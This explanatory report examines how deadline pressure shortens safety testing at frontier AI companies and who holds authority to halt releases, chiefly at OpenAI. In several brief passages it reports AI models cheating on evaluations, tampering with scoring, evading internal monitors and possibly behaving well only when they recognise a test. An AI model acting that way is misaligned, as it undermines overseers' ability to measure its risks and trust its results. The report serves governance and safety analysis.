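# Separation of Duties Between Evaluation Teams and Launch Teams at AI Companies Under Deadline Pressure

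## How an AI model is released, and what separation of duties means

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it is dangerous, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it oversteps the limits its users set. These companies lose money and market position when a release is late. Each has an evaluation team that runs the tests and a launch team of product, research and executive staff that has to release the model on time. Separation of duties is a rule from accounting that the person who wants an action taken cannot be the person who approves it. Applied to AI, it would mean that someone who is not responsible for meeting the release date decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

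### From training to launch

Research staff first train the model on a very large body of text and code, then shape its behaviour in a second stage called post-training. They save copies throughout. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, calls these copies snapshots. Testers also use "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards, to see what the model can do when it does not refuse. The final checkpoint is the copy that customers will use. Evaluation teams start work before it exists. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic based its judgement on both the release candidates and trends across earlier snapshots. A result from an earlier snapshot is evidence about a model similar to the product, and how similar depends on how much training came afterwards.

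Employees usually get a model before the public does, and this is a kind of release. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour, its first such review, before giving staff wide access to an early version on February 24. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced "blocking" evaluations that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

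The evaluation team runs most of the safety tests. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the company that test its models or review its risk assessments, do a smaller part; Anthropic ran most of its Fable and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. A good test needs elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, because a low score may only mean that testers allowed fewer attempts or worse tools than users will have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises this problem and the more fundamental lack of guidance on how to estimate risk from capability tests. These tests measure what a model can do, whereas risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Anthropic acknowledged this gap with Mythos Preview. The model had become too capable for many of the tests with objective scores, so the company relied on trends and on reports from its own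 staff. Late in the process, it also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

Meanwhile, engineers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers (programs that scan conversations and block some of them) and set up monitoring. How extensive these safeguards must be depends on the company's safety framework, its published policy on which abilities trigger which precautions and who decides. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability and delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded from further evidence that the model did meet that level.

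Staff write up the tests and safeguards in a system card, and an executive, an officer or a committee, depending on the company, decides whether to release the model. The public normally reads the card only after that decision, so outsiders' views come too late to affect the launch. OpenAI published Astra's card on September 3, the day it released the model. An accompanying summary, *Safety overview* (2026), disclosed that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI revised the card on September 9 and again on September 22, when it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test.

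Companies often launch a model in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a limited set of organisations getting Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days. In principle, a company can still halt the release between stages.

### Where release dates come from

Competitors' releases set some launch deadlines. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, 2026, and OpenAI released Astra two days later, to headlines such as The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The short gap shows how quickly a company can lose its lead, though it does not prove that either company chose its date because of the other. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major release roughly every 110 days. At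 that pace, a six-week delay takes up more than a third of the time between releases.

Companies also set dates for themselves by announcing them. On September 1 OpenAI told the public that Astra would arrive "soon", and after that it would have had to explain a delay. Partners plan around the date too. On OpenAI's launch page, one partner announces that it is building Astra into the coding agent Devin on launch day, and The Next Web (2026) reported that developers would also get the model through Amazon's cloud service. Investors add to the pressure, since a company raising money or preparing to list its shares would rather do so with a new model on the market. Dates can still change, and OpenAI had slowed Astra earlier in the year to add safety testing. But by the time the last test results come in, many people are counting on the release going ahead.

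### Separation of duties in accounting

Accountants use separation of duties, which they often call "segregation", to prevent theft and catch mistakes. A common example is requiring two signatures on a cheque. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2025) says that ideally no single employee should be able to authorise a transaction, record it in the books and take custody of what results. Someone with all three powers could "commit an irregularity and cover it up". The *Segregation of Duties Handbook* describes four employees in an example local government. One of them, Robert, handles cash but cannot change the ledger or move money between accounts. The other three cannot access customers' payments. Robert could still steal a payment, but he could not alter the records to hide it.

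The same rule appears in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for managers of federal agencies. According to GAO, separation lowers the risk that managers override a control but cannot remove that risk, because two or more employees may collude. Where separation is impractical, for example because there are too few staff, managers have to design another control. GAO also tells them to consider preventive controls, which act before the event, ahead of detective ones, which find the damage afterwards. An approval before launch is preventive, and monitoring how customers use the model is largely detective. For programmes that have to start quickly, GAO advised managers in a 2024 draft of the standards to decide beforehand which preventive controls they can still carry out when time is short, and to strengthen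 detective controls where prevention is not feasible.

In a model release, custody corresponds roughly to control of the model, recording to the test results and the system card, and authorisation to the decision to launch. One important difference is that whether a model is safe enough is a judgement, whereas Robert's deposit either matches the records or doesn't. A launch team can therefore reach the answer it wants without falsifying anything, by taking the more favourable reading of an ambiguous test and sincerely believing it. Two people who won't conspire are enough to prevent fraud, but preventing wishful thinking requires a second person who doesn't want the same answer as the first.

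### How a reviewer can depend on the launch team

A separate job title does not guarantee independence. If the head of evaluation reports to the executive in charge of the launch, every objection goes to the person it inconveniences most. Large companies in other industries address this with internal audit, which checks management's controls and reports directly to the board of directors. Gomez and colleagues work out how an AI company could set up internal audit, and relay researcher Jonas Schuett's doubt about whether it could stay independent in a fast-moving firm still led by its founders. Written promises of separation can lack a reporting line outside management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to "separate teams" with the authority to intervene in launch decisions, but scores the company's framework at 0% for both audit and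 oversight because it found no mention of auditors, a board risk committee or any other governing body. On that evidence, the teams cannot appeal to anyone above management when management overrules them.

A delay also costs evaluators money if their bonuses depend on the launch or their shares gain value from it. Outside evaluators who hope for another contract face similar pressure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research on supposedly external audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, defined its scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results.

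Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, observe that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces, although the risks also depend on how the developer uses and governs the model internally. They want independent evaluators to have employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. This access would let evaluators find out more, but it would not by itself change who pays them.

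The launch team may also control how much time the reviewer has. A reviewer who receives the final checkpoint a few days before launch may have no findings to act on, even with full formal authority. And if the chief executive can dismiss the reviewer, the other protections last only as long as the chief executive tolerates them.

### Advice, veto and approval

Even a fully independent reviewer may have no power over the release. In an advisory review, the decision-maker hears the findings and may reject them. Anthropic's outside testers have this advisory role, and the company writes that their input contributes to its "launch decision-making". A veto lets the reviewer stop the release. It is a form of halt authority, the power to stop or delay a release without the launch team's consent. An approval requirement reverses the default, so the model can't be released until a named reviewer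 approves it.

A veto and an approval requirement have different effects when the reviewer has not yet reached a conclusion. Suppose the tests are half finished on the evening before a launch. If the reviewer has only a veto, the model ships unless they object, on incomplete evidence, to colleagues who have worked towards the date for months. If the launch requires the reviewer's approval, it waits until they give it, so the launch team has a reason to want the tests finished. The reviewer then comes under pressure to approve, and one whom the launch team can replace may do so to avoid being replaced. One remedy in GAO's draft is to require approval from several levels or units for riskier transactions, which would give the launch team more people to persuade. OpenAI's blocking evaluations resemble an approval requirement, though they apply to internal use of a model, not its public launch.

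### The conflict of interest in numbers

A simple model shows why it matters who decides. Let C be the cost to the decider of delaying a release, p the chance that releasing now causes a serious harm, and L the size of that harm in money. The expected loss is p × L. The decider bears only a share s of it, and the rest falls on customers and strangers. A decider who counts only their own losses launches when

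C > s × p × L

Suppose launching a model now carries a 2% chance of causing $5 billion in harm, and delaying the launch costs $50 million. The expected loss from launching is $100 million. A decider who bears all of that loss (s = 1) compares $100 million with $50 million and waits. A decider who bears a tenth of it (s = 0.1) compares $10 million with $50 million and launches. Both have read the same test results and done the arithmetic correctly.

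Better tests may not settle the disagreement. The decider with s = 1 stops launching once p passes 1%, while the decider with s = 0.1 keeps launching until p reaches 10%. If new tests raised the estimate from 2% to 6%, the second decider's share of the expected loss would be $30 million, still less than the cost of waiting. When p is between 1% and 10%, an advisory review won't stop the second decider from launching, even if the review is excellent and the decider believes it. Either someone else has to make the decision, or s has to be raised, for example through legal liability.

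Giving the decision to someone else can also go wrong, because a reviewer who bears part of the harm and none of the cost of delay would block a release over any risk at all. If c is the reviewer's share of the delay's cost, the condition for launching becomes c × C > s × p × L, so the decision depends on the ratio of c to s. A reviewer who bears a tenth of each would decide the same way as someone who bears all of both. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, owning company stock makes a reviewer too willing to launch, because it raises c much more than s.

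The example's $5 billion is not extreme, because the definition of catastrophic risk that Anthropic uses for regulatory purposes includes a single incident that causes $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths. Once L exceeds what a company is worth, bankruptcy caps its losses, so s shrinks as the harm grows.

The formula leaves out a good deal, including the benefits that a delay postpones. C covers only the decider's costs, but customers also lose by waiting. With a model like Astra, those customers include people who would use it to find and repair security flaws. If a delay cost outsiders another $60 million, the total of $110 million would exceed the expected loss, and even a decider who weighed everyone's interests would launch. However, some of C is revenue that goes to a rival, which hurts the company but costs society little overall.

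It also assumes that waiting removes the risk. If further testing only cuts p from 2% to 1%, it saves $50 million, exactly what the delay costs. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, waiting may save less. No existing test produces a figure like 2%, so p is someone's estimate, possibly the launch team's. Decision-makers who care about strangers or the company's reputation will act as if s were higher than their finances imply.

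Companies usually have options between a full launch and waiting, such as a limited release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive security work and withheld it from general sale. The company says its safety framework did not require this restriction.

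## How a fixed release date shortens testing

Tests of the final checkpoint come between the end of training and the launch. If training runs late and the launch date doesn't move, less time is left for testing. Suppose a company plans 150 working days of training and 20 of testing, and training takes 165. The 10% overrun cuts testing by 75%, to five days. The evaluation team didn't cause the delay, but it has to decide which parts of its work to drop.

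### What the evaluation team loses

The easiest way to shorten testing is to run each test fewer times. A company with spare hardware may not have to cut many automated trials, because computers can run many at once. It has to cut more from tests that need people, such as biologists who judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work.

Elicitation is harder to speed up. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what outside evaluators can do in shorter and longer test periods. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build custom software around the model or rerun tests that failed. They rely on public benchmarks and basic prompting, which find obvious weaknesses but can miss abilities that take longer to draw out.

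To gain time, evaluators can start on an earlier checkpoint. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, did this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and published a dated log. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and a newer one on November 7. OpenAI told METR on November 11 that the newer one was final, and on November 12 that a bug might have affected it and METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. The evaluation took two weeks, but METR had to collect nearly all of its reported results after the bug notice.

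A longer test period doesn't automatically solve this. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the version tested is too different from the product. The company would have to stop changing the model during the evaluation, which it can do only if it has left enough time before the launch.

If testing starts late, a team may also find a serious failure only two days before launch, when it can fix the problem but can't learn much about whether the fix works. OpenAI changed the safeguards on GPT-5.5 before releasing it in April 2026, and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious hacking-related jailbreak they had verified. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.) But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, could not properly check the final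 configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Whatever prevented the check, OpenAI launched before AISI could complete it.

Documentation comes last because staff can't finish a system card until they have the test results. It is also the easiest step to postpone, since the product works the same without it.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

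Let p be the chance that a model fails in a single trial, for example by giving dangerous instructions it should refuse. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. So the chance that testers see at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a team cuts its testing from 3,000 trials to 500, its chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials falls from 95% to 39%. The same cut makes almost no difference for a failure that occurs once in 100 trials, which 500 trials still reveal more than 99% of the time. Testing less therefore mainly reduces a company's knowledge of rare failures. These still matter at scale, because a failure rate of one in 1,000 means 10,000 failures a day in a product that handles ten million requests a day.

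If testers see no failures in n trials, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 500 clean trials, the model might still fail about once in every 170 uses.

Confirming that a rare failure has been fixed also takes many trials. Suppose engineers try to fix a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials, and the team then runs 500 trials without seeing it. That would happen 61% of the time even if the fix had done nothing. To have a 95% chance of catching a useless fix, the team has to run about 3,000 trials after the fix, when it may have only a day left before the release.

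### Why real tests find less than this

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the situations the model will meet in use, but in practice failures cluster on particular tasks. OpenAI's system card for o3, released in April 2025, reports that METR caught the model cheating in roughly 1% of all attempts. On one task, speeding up a piece of code, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts.

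When failures cluster in a few kinds of task, a large number of trials can be much less informative than it seems. For example, a model might fail 10% of attempts at one of 100 kinds of task and never fail at the others, for an average failure rate of one in 1,000. A team that spreads 3,000 trials evenly over 30 of those kinds, picked at random, has only about a 30% chance of seeing the failure, because it will probably not have picked the kind where the model fails. Repeating the same tests hardly helps. The team needs to test more kinds of task, which people have to write.

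Testers must also notice a failure when it happens. METR used an AI monitor to search GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. In an earlier trial, the monitor caught 79% of artificial examples. If a detector caught 79% of failures, the 95% in the example above would fall to about 91%. People then have to check what the monitors flag. When METR looked for cheating by the same model, its staff reviewed 27 flagged runs and confirmed cheating in 14.

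Some failures may not show up in tests. METR expected that models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily recognise its tasks as tests. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its failure rate during testing is zero, and no number of trials will reveal the problem. METR found no evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was underperforming on purpose, but was not sure it would have found any. Users who want to misuse a model look for prompts that work and share them, rather than choosing prompts at random.

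### GPT-4o in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first major chance to apply its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Testers did this testing in one week, according to a Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal. Three unnamed people told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush. One of the three said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

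A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed that testing was done in a single week. He said this was long enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. Nobody confirmed the week under their own name, and the claims about pressure also come from unnamed sources. However, William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI that February, publicly described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date.

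The representative's account also shows how a team can prepare for a date it can't move. In April he and company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore change which version OpenAI launched, but not the launch date. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews results and advises the leadership, that the group would have little time to analyse the results.

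The week covered only the tests under the framework. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the system card, which reports that outside red teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour, had access to various snapshots of the model from early March to late June. Their access began more than two months before the May 13 launch and ended about six weeks after it.

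### o3 in April 2025

On April 11, 2025, days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had recently received "just days" to evaluate the company's models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary, says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, released in 2023. One person said that GPT-4's dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A person involved with o3 called the hurry "reckless".

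The Financial Times also described weaker efforts to draw out what models can do. OpenAI had committed to customised tests for misuse, such as fine-tuning a model (training it further) on specialist data to see whether it could help make a biological weapon. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the newspaper found the company had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the finished model.

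OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard requires fine-tuning tests, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods. Its point about automation is fair for tests made up of many repeated trials, since a computer can do in an afternoon what took people weeks. Automation helps less with inventing a test for an ability nobody has thought of yet. If GPT-4's dangerous abilities did take two months to find, it matters whether testers spent that time running tests or working out what to test, and the source didn't say.

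Published accounts from METR are firmer evidence than the unnamed sources. OpenAI's card says METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini spanned 15 days, while METR's own report, as miclchen quotes it, says three weeks. Both are longer than "just days". But METR worked on earlier checkpoints, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes it calling the period "relatively short". METR used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and it expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores. OpenAI's card says outside assessors as a group received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, so other testers may have had only days with the final version.

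The six months for GPT-4 are harder to confirm. Its system card says OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but miclchen found no statement of how long they had access.

### Late documents from Google and xAI

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later Fortune (2025) reported that Google still hadn't published any. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16, promises a detailed technical report once the series is generally available and a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

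Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the six-page card "meager". Fortune reported that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". A longer report appeared in late June, and British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August.

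Neither case proves that testing was short. Google says it finished its tests before release, which may well be true, but outsiders couldn't check this while people were already using the model. The delays also show that neither company required a published card before launch.

### Anthropic's evaluation interval

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline set by its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, which made the evaluations better. It then extended the interval between rounds to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

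The deadline here applied to the tests and not to a launch, but a team that has to finish testing by a certain day will cut corners just as it would before a release. Other admissions in the same review support Anthropic's explanation. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A sceptic could still object that Anthropic exceeded its limit by three days and responded by doubling it, which gave the company twice as long between checks while models were improving quickly. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

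### Test periods since 2024

Companies rarely publish how long their own staff tested a model, so most available figures are for outside evaluators. The table draws mainly on miclchen's list. An AI model compiled the list from system cards and evaluators' reports, and miclchen spot-checked it.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
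| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
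| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Outside evaluators already had about a week in 2024, and since then the time has varied between a few days and a few weeks, so these figures don't show a steady decline. If testing did shrink from months to days, most of the change came between GPT-4 and the autumn of 2024. The comparison is rough, because the evaluators ran different tests and many companies disclosed no testing period. Still, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also reports that outside evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Only GPT-5, which METR first received four weeks before release, comes close.

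A short testing period can end without a formal assessment, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and a second on January 26. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo's role was only advisory, so the launch could go ahead without its assessment.

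Anthropic reportedly did not let AISI, which had tested earlier models, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites unnamed people quoted by the Financial Times. Ticong could not establish why AISI was not given access, so a tight schedule is only one possible reason. OpenAI, by contrast, made time for more tests that year by delaying GPT-6 Astra.

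Short tests do less harm when a model is far from dangerous. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated 2 hours 42 minutes and was 95% confident that the true figure was below six hours. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the catastrophes it was assessing, so its conclusion could hold even if the estimate was much too low.

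By June 2026 that margin was much harder to measure. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on its tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if those attempts were left out. METR considered none of these estimates robust, but still concluded from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. METR attributed the measurement problem to cheating, not a lack of time. But better measurements would require harder tasks that a model can't cheat on, and evaluators can rarely build those in the week or two before a launch.

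## Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, can delay or stop the release. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework, contains most of the internal rules. The committee's power is also part of agreements that OpenAI made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

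| Who | Power over a release | Advisory or binding | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | Report test results to the SAG | Advisory | Releasing an untested model would break the framework, but evaluators can't block it |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends release, more tests or more safeguards | Advisory | Leadership can decide without it |
| Chief executive or delegate | Approves or rejects the release | Binding unless directors intervene | No release |
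| Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt the release | Binding under the 2025 agreements | Unclear, because OpenAI hasn't published the terms |
| Board of directors | Can reverse leadership's decision | Binding | Leadership's decision stands |

### From test results to a recommendation

Before OpenAI releases a new frontier model, staff run automated tests for three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases a known risk of severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

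The results go to the SAG, a group of leaders from across the company, in a Capabilities Report. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can first ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or outside tests. For a model at the High level, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the protections and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so the reviewers must also consider the launch schedule.

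The SAG mostly advises, but it approves the threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm, and it decides unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model. A launch team therefore shouldn't be able to avoid the tests by calling a much more capable model a minor update.

The evaluators' reporting line is less clear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Either way, different senior staff are now responsible for different risks.

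Whom Jain reports to matters more for independence. The previous head of safety was reportedly leaving in July, and Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, wrote that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. If Jain reports to that executive, the evaluators' objections go to someone who also has to get models built. This arrangement may help safety early in development, because the executive could order changes to a model's training without negotiating with another department, but it is a poor one for deciding whether a finished model is safe to release.

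### What the chief executive can overrule

The SAG sends all its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a delegate. Leadership makes the final decision on release and can accept "any residual risks", so the chief executive could launch a model even if the SAG reports that its safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI does promise in the same document not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but a chief executive who disagrees with the SAG can conclude that the safeguards are sufficient and release the model without admitting to a breach.

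Leadership can also decide before the SAG has reached a view. In OpenAI's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule is reasonable in that, without it, reviewers could block a release indefinitely by asking for more tests, without ever arguing that the model was dangerous. Some decisions, such as withdrawing a harmful model, also can't wait for a meeting. But the rule isn't limited to emergencies, and the framework sets no minimum time for a review. If the SAG is still reading the results on the evening before a launch, leadership can go ahead without it. The SAG knew in advance that it would have little time to review GPT-4o.

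Leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI says this balances continuity with fresh perspectives. The one-year terms also mean that a chief executive who found the group too cautious could replace all its members within a year without dismissing anyone from the company.

Overruling the SAG leaves a record. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. For major releases, the company also promises to publish its reasons for deploying the model. An executive who rejected a clear warning would therefore risk having staff find out. But staff would find no such warning if leadership launched the model before the SAG reached a recommendation.

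OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it has to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But leadership has the final say on whether OpenAI has met these conditions, and it would be deciding just after a competitor's launch had increased the pressure to release.

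### The overdue update

Under the framework's strictest rule, which covers Critical models, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. When OpenAI wrote the rule in April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable. It had not made that update by September 1, 2026, when it designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

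By then the company had slowed some training and publicly described new protections, so it could argue that it had specified the safeguards elsewhere. Not For Private Gain (2026), written by staff at the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, objects that OpenAI was improvising these measures when it already needed them. The objection is strong because a company that writes its standard after the model exists can tailor it to what is achievable before launch. Inside OpenAI, leadership makes the final decision on whether such measures are enough.

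OpenAI promised on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, to "evolve" the framework to combine safeguards for training and deployment. On September 28, the company said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its training practices. It published an overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18, but the April 2025 rules on who decides still appear to be in force.

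The August post describes one rule that favours stopping, but it applies to training and testing, not release. When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. For a release, leadership may go ahead while the SAG is still uncertain.

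OpenAI also seems to have an oversight body that the framework doesn't mention, called the "Mission Advisory Council". In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom the company had just dismissed, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SSC, the SAG and the council as the groups responsible for overseeing safety.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman was therefore helping to review decisions he was responsible for. After a 90-day review, the company announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee chaired by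 the computer scientist Zico Kolter. That September, Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman was no longer a member.

The SSC gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain goes through one by one. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The SSC remained a committee of the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety and security in developing and deploying models and can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release. Its chair may observe the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board.

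Kolter interprets this remit broadly. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), he said the committee would deal with far more than "existential concerns". The article's examples range from weapons of mass destruction to badly designed chatbots that harm people's mental health. The SSC could therefore stop a release over a danger that the SAG never considers under the Preparedness Framework, which covers only the most severe harms.

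The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In the earlier formula for the launch decision, the losses from delay therefore exclude the company's lost revenue but still include the benefits users would lose by waiting.

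A director could still justify considering revenue by arguing that OpenAI needs it to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that humanity is better off if it does. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions count as safety and security issues. The duty applies to directors, and although Altman is one, someone who makes the release decision for him might not be.

Not For Private Gain describes the SSC's power as a contractual "approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Outsiders can't tell whether the company needs the SSC's approval before it acts or the SSC can only veto its actions, because neither the contract nor the board resolution that defines the SSC's authority is public.

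Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, suggests that releases at least sometimes wait for the committee. He said the SSC had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more data before "final review" had held up other models. He also said nobody had pushed back.

### How independent the committee is

When Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not also on the company's board. The others supervised a company they also helped run, so a director who had supported a launch plan in a company meeting might later have to decide, for the nonprofit, whether to stop it.

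Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, most of the directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in its industry that could affect their judgement. Not For Private Gain also acknowledges that Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board would count as independent by a narrow definition. That definition covers the chief executive's influence over his employees, but not directors who have their own reasons to want the company to do well.

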